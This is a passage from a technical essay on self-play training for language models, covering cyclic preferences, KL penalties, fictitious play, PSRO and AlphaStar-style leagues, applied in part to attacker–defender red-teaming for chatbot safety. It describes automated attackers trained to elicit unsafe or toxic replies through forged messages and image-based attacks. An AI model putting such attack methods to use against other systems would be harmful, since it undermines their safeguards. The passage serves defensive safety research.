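| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
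| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Let a policy write A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. A rival that always writes A beats it with probability

a/2 + 2b/3 + c/3 = 1/2 + (b − c)/6

which is at most one half only if b is no larger than c. In the same way, a rival that always writes B requires c to be no larger than a, and one that always writes C requires a to be no larger than b. All three conditions hold only if a, b and c are equal, so the solution is to write each answer a third of the time. A policy that always writes A loses to C two-thirds of the time.

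A small change in the population can completely change the policy that maximises reward, but it barely changes the Nash solution. If 34% of people hold the first voter's ranking and 33% hold each of the others, A gets a slightly higher reward score than B or C. Without a KL penalty, a policy that maximises the score writes only A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. If the extra percentage point moves to the second voter's ranking, the policy switches entirely to B. The Nash solution in the first case is 34% A, 32% B and 34% C, and this shift changes each share by at most two percentage points. Munos and colleagues make the same argument with a different set of preferences, and regard the mixture as a better match for people's varied tastes.

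### How self-play approaches the mixture

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can find this solution with a single policy. In a symmetric game, two players that start with the same strategy and follow the same learning rule remain identical, so one can be dropped. The remaining policy produces several answers, and each answer's reward is the share of the others that it beats.

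The theorem guarantees that after T rounds, the average policy is within 2·Reg(T)/T of the solution, where Reg(T) is the learner's total regret. It doesn't cover the checkpoint kept in practice, which is the one that does best on validation data.

Swamy and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks rather than language models. With three options and cyclic preferences, it learned the equilibrium mixture almost exactly. A policy trained on a continually updated reward model settled on a single option instead of cycling, perhaps because the reward model also learned from older behaviour.

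In another test, a simulated four-legged robot walked across a plane, and the preference favoured positions a little further round a circle than the robot's current one. At equilibrium, the robot ends up in every direction equally often. During training, the average was close to this equilibrium, but the latest policy kept cycling, with the robot's final position moving round in full circles.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method for language models, SPPO, in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Its ideal update is multiplicative weights, where each answer's payoff is its win rate against the current policy. The next table applies this rule to the three voters, with a step size η of 6. The last column gives the win rate of the best possible rival.

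| Update | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 54% |
| 5 | 13% | 26% | 61% | 58% |
| 9 | 14% | 76% | 10% | 61% |
| 14 | 87% | 7% | 7% | 63% |
| Average of 0 to 13 | 33% | 38% | 29% | 51% |

The policy moves from A to C to B and back to A, and its mix is more lopsided after one cycle than at the start. But no rival beats the average policy by much. Wu and colleagues' theorem also covers the average policy, whose duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the step size shrinks at the same rate.

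Their experiment ran for only three rounds and kept the last policy. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and a small preference model called PairRM compared them. The researchers then trained the model on the best and worst answer to each prompt. They set η to 1,000. An exact update with that value would be almost a best response, but a network trained briefly in each round probably moves much less.

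Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and then 28.5% over three rounds. PairRM also preferred each new version to the earlier ones, so those versions did not form a cycle, though three rounds may be too few to complete one.

Optimistic updates, which count the latest payoff twice, can bring the last policy to the equilibrium. In the three-voter game with a step size of η = 3, each ordinary update near the equilibrium takes the policy about 4% further away, while each optimistic update brings it about 5% closer. With η = 6, optimistic updates no longer bring it closer. Cai and colleagues cite a proof that the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly under optimistic multiplicative weights.

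*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies optimistic updates to language models. It proves a better bound on the duality gap than earlier self-play methods have, but acknowledges that the last policy may not converge because its game has no KL penalty. Munos and colleagues and Tiapkin and colleagues both prove that the last policy converges in games with this penalty.

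### SPIN has a fixed target

SPIN, introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), also trains a model against its previous version, but it isn't a preference game of this kind because no judge compares the model's answers with each other. Wu and colleagues explain that SPIN instead always labels the human-written answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser.

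The human answers don't change in response to the model, so cyclic preferences can't make the model cycle. But a fixed target also limits how far the model can improve, because once its answers are indistinguishable from the human ones, it has nothing more to learn from the comparison.

### How often judges are non-transitive

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured cycles in the preferences of two model judges. Each judge compared three models' answers to the same instructions, seeing every pair twice in each order. The experiment covered four sets of three models, some close in quality and some far apart.

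*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama-3 judges on two public collections of answers, varying the order of presentation. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested newer judges on long answers to questions. It excluded groups of answers in which two verdicts already ruled out a cycle, so its cycle rates are higher than they would be across all groups.

| Judge | Source | Share of cyclic verdicts |
|---|---|---|
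| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9–22.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 15.3% |

A judge that compared three answers in pairs and flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cyclic. GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its verdicts depended on which answer was shown first.

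Cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were most common when the three models it compared were similar in quality. Some cycles occurred even when every verdict stayed the same after the order of the two responses was swapped, so order bias was not the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the order bias but increased the number of cycles.

### Noise, near-ties and real disagreement

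A person with consistent preferences can still give cyclic verdicts. Suppose they give the wrong verdict with probability e on each comparison. Two verdicts on the same pair then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), and verdicts on the three pairs among three options form a cycle with half that probability, e(1 − e).

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. By the calculation above, that much noise alone would produce cycles in 16% of cases, a higher rate than any judge's in the table except GPT-3.5-Turbo's. For pairs in which people had only a slight preference, agreement was 58.6%, which would produce cycles in 21% of cases. The sample is small, and real error rates differ between pairs, but the comparison shows that cycle rates like those in the table are weak evidence of cyclic preferences.

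Averaging over many prompts removes most of this noise. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 models on their overall win rates, they found no cycles. Munos and colleagues had a large model compare 14 policies on a summarisation task, and their results do contain some cycles. A policy with weights averaged over training beat one trained on an ordinary reward model 51.0% of the time, the reward-trained policy beat a self-play policy 51.1% of the time, and the self-play policy beat the averaged one 51.2% of the time. Margins this small could easily be noise. Another of the 14 policies beat all the others at least 53% of the time.

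Some cycles may still reflect real disagreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean preference data, lists conflicting groups of annotators as a common cause of cycles, along with near-ties and subjective tasks. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a mixture of several consistent rankings can explain cycles in a language model's choices. Such a mixture is like the three-voter example within a single model, and taking more samples would not remove the resulting cycles.

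None of these measurements shows how often large groups of people have strongly cyclic preferences over answers to the same prompt. The best indirect evidence comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, where methods that allow for cycles barely improved predictions. But those votes compare whole models across many prompts, which could hide cycles on individual prompts.

Even a real cycle may not affect training much. An answer that beat A, B and C would end the cycle among them, as the combined check does in the two-attack game. A cycle of near-ties also does little harm. If each majority in the three-voter example were 51% instead of 67%, a policy that always wrote A would lose to its best rival only 51% of the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) measures how far preferences depart from a difference between scores, and proves that when the departure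 is small, Nash learning with a KL penalty gives nearly the same policy as training with an ordinary reward model.

Cycles strong enough to destabilise training therefore seem uncommon, and most measured cycles look like noise or near-ties. Strong cycles are most likely on questions of taste or values, where groups of similar size disagree and no answer satisfies them all. Self-play may make near-ties more common, because it compares answers from the same policy, which tend to be similar in quality. The policy could then keep changing its style without getting much better or worse. Developers could check for this by saving several versions of the policy and having separate groups of people compare the versions' answers to the same prompts. If the same cycle appeared in every group with clear margins, it would be unlikely to be noise.

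## Whether a pretrained starting point and a KL penalty prevent cycling

Self-play with language models has two features that may protect it from cycling. Training starts from a pretrained model, which can already attack, defend, argue and answer in many ways, and it usually includes a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model. The reference model is often the starting model, so the two features are easy to confuse, but they work differently. A capable starting model could help because it may already have defences that cover many attacks at once. The penalty changes the payoffs of the game, and would do so even if the reference model chose its answers at random.

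### The two-attack game with a penalty

For preference games, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, define the payoff of policy π₁ against policy π₂ as

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β·D(π₁‖π_ref) + β·D(π₂‖π_ref)

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) is the probability that people prefer the answer from π₁, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent's penalty has a plus sign, so the two payoffs still add up to a constant. This game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, however cyclic the preferences are.

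A training step of size η changes the probability of each answer y to

new π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · π(y)^(1−ηβ) · e^(η·P(y ≻ π))

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. If β is zero, this is multiplicative weights. Otherwise, each step also blends the current policy with the reference.

The same rule works for the two-attack game, with each option's payoff in place of P. The next table uses the earlier starting point and step size (η = 0.5), with each player's starting mix as that player's reference and β = 0.5.

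| Update | Defender checks for forgeries, no penalty | Defender checks for forgeries, with penalty | Attacker sends forgeries, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 47% | 57% | 22% |
| 8 | 7% | 49% | 42% |
| 12 | 33% | 63% | 38% |
| 16 | 95% | 55% | 33% |
| Eventually | Never settles | 57% | 36% |

The penalty turns the outward spiral into an inward one. The defender drops to 46%, climbs to 63%, drops to 54%, and settles at 57%.

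A KL penalty that is too weak for the step size doesn't stop the players from spiralling away from equilibrium. If the penalty coefficient β is 0.05 and the step size η stays at 0.5, players close to equilibrium still move almost 10% further from it with each update, compared with 12% without a penalty. If η is also reduced to 0.05, the players spiral inwards, and each lap multiplies their distance from equilibrium by about 0.86. Without a penalty, each lap at that step size multiplies the distance by 1.17.

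### How large a step the penalty can stabilise

Nan and colleagues prove a general limit for preference games. If π* is the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, then

D(π*‖new π) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · D(π*‖π), provided that η ≤ 4β/(1 + 4β²)

The limit comes from a delay. Each update responds to the opponent's current policy, but the opponent is a copy of the learner, so it moves at the same time. Let M be the divergence of the new policy from the old one, and G its divergence from the equilibrium. The proof first shows that

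D(π*‖new π) ≤ (1 − ηβ)·D(π*‖π) − (1 − ηβ)·M − ηβ·G + E

where E is the error that the delay causes. This error is at most η·√(M·G), which is never more than (η/4β)·M + ηβ·G. The two terms in G cancel, and what remains besides the first term is

−(1 − ηβ − η/(4β))·M

If the bracket is zero or positive, this can only bring the policy closer to equilibrium. That requires η·(β + 1/(4β)) ≤ 1, which rearranges to the limit above.

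The guaranteed speed depends heavily on β, because a weaker penalty pulls less and also requires smaller steps:

| β | Largest step size η | Guaranteed reduction per update | Updates to halve the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.198 | 0.99% | 70 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0004% | 173,000 |

This is a worst case over all preference games, and milder cycles allow much larger steps. In the three-voter game, with β at 0.05 and an even mix as the reference, the best step size near the equilibrium is about 4.3, which reduces the divergence by 21% per update.

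Koriyama and Liang prove a bound that takes this into account. Their algorithm lets the opponent respond fully in each round before the policy updates, and how fast it converges depends on how far the preferences depart from a difference between scores. For the three voters with β at 0.05, the bound guarantees a reduction of about 8% per round. If each majority were 51% instead of 67%, both players could jump to their best responses every round and still converge. Since most measured preference cycles look like noise or near-ties, a modest penalty may be enough to prevent cycling.

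Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed for Nash learning, trains the policy against the same kind of blend. Its last policy also converges, though the bound on its error doesn't shrink by a constant factor per step. Sampling from the blend takes a lot of compute with language models. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours.

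### From exact updates to neural networks

These guarantees assume that each update computes the new probability of every answer exactly. A neural network instead learns through noisy updates to its weights, and each update affects many answers at once. For this case, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that simple self-play converges if β is above a threshold that depends on how much the policy changes when its weights change. They don't know whether the threshold is a real limit or a weakness of the proof, but in their small experiments, training with a low β sometimes moved the policy away from equilibrium.

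The same β may also mean something different in a training script than in the theorem. In the theorem, the payoff is between 0 and 1, and the KL divergence covers the whole answer. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so if a quarter of the attempts succeed, each reward counts 2.3 times as much relative to the penalty. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* gives the preference score as a reward at every token (the short piece of text a model writes in one step). In its safety experiments, each token's reward counts 5% less than the one before, so the rewards credited to an early token can add up to nearly 20 times the score. A β of 0.05 could therefore be strong in one system and weak in another.

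### What a fixed anchor costs

In the two-attack game with β at 0.5, the defender settles on running the forgery check 57% of the time because its reference favours that check. An attacker that sends only images then succeeds 57% of the time, compared with 50% at the original equilibrium. More training doesn't lower this rate, since the defender is already at the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. The defender would settle at 76% with β at 2 and at 50.1% with β at 0.05, though reaching 50.1% would require small steps and many more updates.

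The drawback of the KL penalty could be more serious for a real defender, because its reference model is often unsafe. The penalty stabilises training, but it also preserves some of the behaviour that training is meant to remove. Suppose the reference model gives an unsafe reply to some prompt 74% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a safe reply and −1 for an unsafe one. By the formula that Paulus and colleagues use, the best policy still gives an unsafe reply 28% of the time when the penalty's weight, β, is 1, and 5% of the time when β is 0.5.

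*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes the same problem in games with hidden information. It notes that magnetic mirror descent, which pulls each player towards a fixed "magnet" policy, is guaranteed to converge only to an equilibrium of the game as altered by that pull. The resulting strategies can therefore remain exploitable in the original game however long training lasts.

### Moving the anchor

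One way to reduce the bias is to let training settle, make the resulting policy the new reference, and repeat. In the two-attack game with β at 0.5, the defender first settles at 57%. If both players take their settled mixes as references after each stage, the defender settles at 46%, then 47%, then 49.6%. The best attacker's success rate falls from 57% to 54%, 53% and 50.4%. The penalty is strong enough to stop the cycle at every stage, and the bias fades because the reference keeps improving.

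*Magnetic Preference Optimization* proves that this works in general for preference games. Within each stage, magnetic mirror descent reduces the divergence from the altered equilibrium by a constant factor per update, if the step is small enough. Each stage's altered equilibrium is closer to an equilibrium of the original game than the previous stage's, unless the sequence has already reached one. The main proof assumes that each stage reaches its altered equilibrium exactly, and the paper extends it to stages that reach it approximately. In practice, the method moves the anchor after a set number of updates, because it is hard to tell when a language model has converged.

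The researchers tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small open model, with three rounds of self-play on safety prompts. A separate model scored the danger of the replies to one set of prompts, where lower scores are safer. The average fell from 6.4 before training to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 after the three rounds. A version trained on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only −4.2. GPT-4o preferred the final model's reply on 79.5% of test questions and the original model's on 9.6%.

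Keeping the anchor fixed gave clearly worse results. The researchers attribute this to the bias of a fixed anchor. But a moving anchor also lets the model move further from its starting point, which could improve its safety even in a game with no cycles. They compared each version with the original model and did not report matches between early and late versions, so we can't tell from the results whether the moving anchor prevented a cycle.

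In theory, it makes no difference whether the KL penalty is a separate term in the training objective or a deduction from the reward. In the experiments, deducting it from the reward produced much smaller gains than using a separate term. This may be partly because the two versions used different weights, 0.2 for the separate term and 0.02 for the deduction.

Tiapkin and colleagues use two anchors. The first is the original reference, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The second is the policy from the previous stage, whose penalty has weight β/η, where η is now the step size for a whole stage. This second anchor makes each stage more stable but doesn't affect the final policy, because its penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing. Each completed stage reduces the divergence from equilibrium by a factor of at least 1 + η/2, and β no longer needs to be above a threshold.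 Unlike Magnetic Preference Optimization, the method converges to the equilibrium of the game with the original penalty, so that penalty still biases the result.

Their practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the second anchor with a running average of the model's weights. AdvGame also uses running averages, but to write its training examples. On simulated preference games, with 25 runs per method, Nash Prox got closer to equilibrium than the other methods, which all moved away from it at some point. On Gemma-3-4B, a separate judge preferred Nash Prox's answers to Online IPO's 56.3% of the time. Online IPO is a close comparison because it differs mainly in having no second anchor. But the final model's higher win rate doesn't establish that Online IPO cycled, because less noisy training could also explain it.

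### Penalties and step sizes in language-model training

The weights in published preference games vary widely:

| Training run | Weight of the KL penalty | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic Preference Optimization, safety | 0.2 | Moves during training |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization, general ability | 0.3 | Moves during training |
| Same, with the penalty in the reward | 0.02 | Moves during training |
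| Nan and colleagues | 0.0025 to 0.000625 | Fixed |

Nan and colleagues come closest to testing how the penalty and step size affect stability. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO, an existing method that approximates the update formula above, and with their own method, DENPO. DENPO adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one, and it searches for opponents that expose gaps in the training data. The next table gives each version's win rate on a public set of chat questions, judged by GPT-4 Turbo and averaged over three runs. The original model scored 28.6%.

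| Step size η | β | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 45.8% | 44.3% |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 26.8% | 47.9% |

With β at 0.0025, the theorem allows a step size of at most 0.01, so even the smallest step in the table is about 13,000 times too large. INPO still worked well at that step size, probably because a network that trains briefly in each round moves only part of the way to the exact update. At the largest step size, the trained model was worse than the original.

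Cyclic preferences can't have caused this instability, though it resembles the kind described in the theory. The training judge was an ordinary reward model, which gives each answer a single score and so ranks answers consistently. The experiment also halved β when it doubled the step size in the last two rows, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. DENPO stayed stable at the same values of β, which suggests that staying close to the previous policy, or collecting better data, can matter more than the pull towards the original model.

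In attacker–defender training, a KL penalty may do little to stop attacks from narrowing. Against a frozen defender, the best attacker weights each attack by e^(s/β) relative to the reference model, where s is the attack's success rate and β is the penalty's coefficient. In Tava's experiment, attacks that resembled recent winners had an advantage of about 14 percentage points. If β were 0.05, that advantage would eventually multiply an attack's odds relative to the others by about 16. If β were 0.005, the factor would be over a trillion, and the penalty would hardly restrain the attacker.

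Limiting the size of each update doesn't prevent narrowing either, because many small updates in the same direction add up. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), attackers trained with such limits kept only 61% to 63% of their original diversity after 24 updates. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that existing remedies for diversity collapse did not make its attacks more diverse, because they act mainly on the choice of individual tokens. A KL penalty also acts on token probabilities, so an attacker could satisfy it by varying its wording while using the same strategy.

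Developers could test directly whether the KL penalty prevents cycling by training the same attacker and defender several times, changing only the penalty weight, and making a cross-play matrix for each run. If it does, old attacks should start working again in runs with weak penalties and stay defeated in runs with strong ones. The developers would also need to count unsafe replies, because a strong penalty could stop the cycle by keeping the defender close to an unsafe reference model.

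### Evidence from Diplomacy and Stratego

Researchers have anchored self-play to human behaviour in the board game Diplomacy. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022), Jacob and colleagues penalised a program for departing from a model trained to imitate people. The program predicted human moves as well as the imitation model did, and played much better. Bakhtin and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Two versions of their program played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people and came first and third in the Elo ratings.

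In Diplomacy, however, the human anchor was meant to keep the program from developing conventions that people don't share, which can happen when it trains only against itself. Such conventions are a problem because the game's seven players need to cooperate. The results show that an anchor to human play can make a program stronger among people, but not that the anchor stopped a cycle. The convergence theorems above don't apply either, because they cover two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

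Stratego is closer to the setting of those theorems. It is a two-player zero-sum game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces, so good players have to be unpredictable. Perolat and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that reached the all-time top three on an online platform with expert human players. Its learning method, regularised Nash dynamics, subtracts a KL penalty from the reward and periodically makes the current policy the new reference. Each new reference changes the rewards, which creates a new game. Holeček and Lisý explain that this sequence of games leads to an equilibrium of the original one.

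DeepNash learned Stratego from scratch, without human games, so a moving anchor can support strong self-play even without a pretrained start. But the game is too large for anyone to compute how exploitable the final program is. Fixed rules also determine who wins at Stratego, so DeepNash's success doesn't establish that the same method would work with a fallible judge.

### How much a pretrained start can protect

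The best argument that a pretrained start helps prevent cycling comes from the changed two-attack game, where the combined check ended the cycle only because the defender had some chance of trying it from the start. A pretrained model has some chance of writing almost any sensible reply, including one that weighs several warning signs together. Training can then make an existing defence more common, rather than having to produce it from scratch.

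The cross-play matrices from AgentSafeEvo and DACE fit this account, since both systems started from pretrained models and neither matrix shows a large cycle. But neither study varied the starting model's ability, so other features of the training could explain the result. A better test would repeat such a run with weaker and stronger versions of the same pretrained model.

The spinning-top picture can support either side. A model that starts with great skill could avoid most cycles, but broad knowledge of language doesn't make a model an expert at resisting attacks. The original model in Liu and colleagues' experiment failed on most disguised harmful requests. A pretrained model could therefore start at middling skill, in the widest part of the top, where it can use many strategies but can't yet combine them.

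A pretrained model can also appear stable because it almost never samples a better answer. Nan and colleagues describe a game in which answer A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C are evenly matched. The reference model writes B almost every time, and A and C with a probability of only e^(−1/(4β)) each. INPO trains the policy on pairs of its own answers, so until the policy samples A or C, every pair compares B with itself and the policy learns nothing. With β at 0.01, the first A or C would take about 18 billion pairs on average to appear. Until then, the policy could stay unchanged even though a policy that always wrote A would beat it almost every time.

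The example makes the reference model worse as β gets smaller, so it doesn't show that weakening the penalty slows exploration for a given reference model. Exploration is slow because the pretrained model rarely writes the better answer. In safety training, that rare answer might be an unusual attack or the defence against it, and flat rewards would then be due to a lack of exploration.

Neither a pretrained starting point nor a KL penalty reliably prevents forgetting. Developers normally measure the penalty on the prompts in the current batch, which the attacker largely determines in an attacker–defender game. If the attacker stops forging messages, for example, the penalty no longer covers the defender's replies to forgeries, and updates on other prompts can change those replies without increasing the penalty. Developers could also measure the penalty on a stored sample of old attacks,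 but the original model would be a poor reference if it failed against them. A better reference would be the checkpoint that resisted those attacks best while still answering harmless requests.

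## Training against many opponents: past versions, populations and leagues

A KL penalty doesn't protect a defender's old skills on prompts that the current attacker no longer sends. Developers can keep such prompts in training by saving earlier attackers and continuing to train the defender against them. A saved attacker is more useful than a stored list of its prompts because it can write new attacks of the same kind.

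### Fictitious play against all past versions

In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, each new version of a player is a best response to an even mixture of all the opponent's past versions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the mixture of versions converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

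In the two-attack game, suppose the defender's first version checks for forgeries 80% of the time and the attacker's first version uses both tricks equally. With fictitious play, the defender's mixture of versions checks for forgeries 69% of the time after 20 versions and 46% after 100. The best attacker's success rate against the mixture falls from 69% to 54%. But each version after the first makes only one kind of check, so the best attacker beats the newest version every time. The versions also keep cycling, and the phases get longer because each new version shifts the average less. As with multiplicative weights, the guarantee applies only to the average, not to the version developers would ship.

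Past opponents can still improve the final model if one defence covers every attack. Suppose some saved attackers forge messages, others use images, and the defender can check for both at once. Checking for both then scores higher than either single check, even if the newest attacker uses only images. A defender that forgot how to reject forgeries would lose reward immediately. Training against past versions therefore discourages forgetting, but it can't make the final model stable when the payoffs themselves force a cycle.

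### Prioritised sampling

Samvelyan points out that an even mixture can waste many games on opponents that are much too weak to teach the learner anything. Prioritised fictitious self-play, which Vinyals and colleagues introduced, instead chooses the saved opponent B for agent A with probability

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where x_B is the estimated probability that A beats B, and the sum covers all the candidates C. The researchers used two versions of f:

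f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^k and f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The first favours the opponents that beat A most often, and a higher k makes the preference stronger. The second favours opponents close to A's own level, which helps an agent that would otherwise lose nearly every game. The table gives the share of games for three invented opponents.

| A's win rate against the opponent | Even mixture | f_hard, k = 1 | f_hard, k = 2 | f_var |
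|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| 70% | 33% | 32% | 20% | 42% |
| 40% | 33% | 63% | 80% | 48% |

Prioritising matters most when one specialist has found a narrow weakness. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against 99 saved opponents but only 10% against the hundredth. An even mixture gives the specialist 1% of the games, so the agent could ignore it and still have a high average win rate. Weighting by f_hard gives the specialist 15% of the games if k is 1 and 77% if k is 2.

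This sampling rule has no convergence guarantee of its own, though Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a way to approximately maximise the worst result instead of the average. The rule also needs current win rates, because an opponent that always loses gets no more games, and the agent could then forget how to beat it without the recorded win rate changing. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, ran separate evaluation matches to keep its estimates up to date. In safety training, where attackers may succeed only 2% or 3% of the time, it could take thousands of attempts to learn which saved attacker is the most dangerous.

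Vinyals and colleagues compared these methods in a simplified version of AlphaStar's training. To measure forgetting, they took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over the run. Plain self-play scored 46%, while the three methods that used past opponents scored 69% to 71%. But training only against past versions produced weaker agents, with Elo ratings of 1143 for even sampling and 1273 for prioritised sampling, compared with 1519 for self-play. Splitting the games equally between self-play and prioritised past opponents gave the best rating, 1540, with little forgetting. An agent apparently needs regular games against the latest opponents to improve quickly, as well as some against old ones.

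### Policy-space response oracles

The next method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), also works out how to mix the saved strategies. Bighashdel and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. The developers start with at least one strategy for each player, play every pair against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. They solve the table, usually for a Nash equilibrium, which gives each strategy a probability.
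3. For each player, they freeze the opponent's mixture and train a new strategy against it.
4. They add the new strategies to the table, play the missing pairs and return to step 2. They can stop when new strategies gain almost nothing.

The "oracle" is whatever procedure finds the new strategy in step 3. It may use reinforcement learning, search or evolution.

In the two-attack game, suppose the populations start with a defender that checks for forgeries and an attacker that sends them. The first pass adds an attacker that uses images, and the second adds a defender that checks images. The table now contains the whole game, and its equilibrium is the even mix. The loop stops because no new strategy can do better against that mix. Fictitious play was still four percentage points away from the even mix after 100 versions.

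In any finite game, PSRO with a Nash equilibrium in step 2 eventually reaches an equilibrium of the full game, as long as step 3 has some chance of finding any improvement that exists. But the populations may first have to include every possible strategy, and Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that some games take exponentially many passes. No developer could collect every strategy available to a language model, so in practice the loop ends early.

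Even then, apart from errors in the table, the defender's mixture does at least as well against every saved attacker as it does at the table's equilibrium. This protects the mixture from cycling and forgetting among known opponents. The newest defender on its own lacks this protection, because step 3 may have trained it against only a few of the saved attackers. Bighashdel and colleagues describe a related problem, in which new strategies overfit to the equilibrium of an incomplete table. One remedy is to give every saved strategy a minimum share of the training games.

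Step 3 takes a lot of computation because each new strategy needs its own training run. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, replaced the training with a language model that writes each strategy as a short program. They tested this method in matches of 1,000 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against 43 hand-written programs. Their least exploitable version lost to its toughest opponent by 25 points on average, while PSRO with reinforcement learning lost to its own toughest opponent by 423. Rock–paper–scissors is far simpler than conversation, so the result doesn't show that this method would find attacks on a chatbot.

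### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's league adds agents trained to find weaknesses. StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units and buildings. For each race, DeepMind trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, for a total of 12 learners. Each learner began as a model that imitated human players, and a KL term penalized it for departing from that model.

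| Role | Opponents | Saving and resetting |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, prioritised; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Saves a copy at regular intervals and never resets |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, plus their past versions while it is losing badly | Saves a copy after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit, then resets |
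| League exploiter | All past players, prioritised | Saves a copy after beating every player in over 70% of games, or at a time limit, then has a 25% chance of resetting |

Resetting returns an exploiter to the human-imitating model, so it can search for a different weakness. An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. A main exploiter targets narrow weaknesses in the current main agents, while a league exploiter searches for weaknesses that the whole league shares. Once the league saves an exploiter, the main agents can play against it again and learn to beat it.

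*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a similar league and contrasts it with PSRO. The league's main agent has to beat every agent in the population, whereas a new PSRO strategy only has to beat the equilibrium mixture.

In the simplified setup, main agents trained without exploiters had an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. By Elo's formula, a player with that total lead of 284 points would win about 84% of games. In the full run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, and the equilibrium over all saved players gave little weight to old ones. Vinyals and colleagues take this as evidence that the league didn't cycle or regress. However, the proof for fictitious play doesn't automatically cover the league, because the league uses uneven mixtures and gives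 its players different roles.

### An early PSRO experiment with chatbots

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* applied PSRO to chatbot safety in 2023, using populations of attackers and defenders built from a 3-billion-parameter model. Each dialogue had three rounds. The first attack came from a collection of human-written prompts, and the attacker wrote the other two. A toxicity model scored the defender's replies. The attacker's reward was the toxicity score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender's reward was the negative of the attacker's.

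Estimated exploitability, a lower bound on the true value, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 passes. The success rate of the human-written prompts fell from 52% to 1%, and the overall attack success rate ended at about 10%.

The researchers also trained models against a single fixed opponent. In the next table, a positive toxicity score means the attacker won on average.

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
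|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against the fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| Trained with populations | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | Fixed | +10.02 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | Trained with populations | −6.90 |

Both specialists beat the opponent they had trained against and lost to a model from the populations. This is good evidence against training with a single fixed opponent. But these comparisons don't include ordinary self-play against the latest opponent, so they can't separate the benefit of keeping old opponents from the benefit of having opponents that learn.

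The populations also didn't make up for a poor toxicity model. When the researchers trained that model on 30,000 examples instead of 300,000, it overfitted. The game became much less stable, and the competing models' outputs narrowed more severely.

### Past attackers in ARLAS

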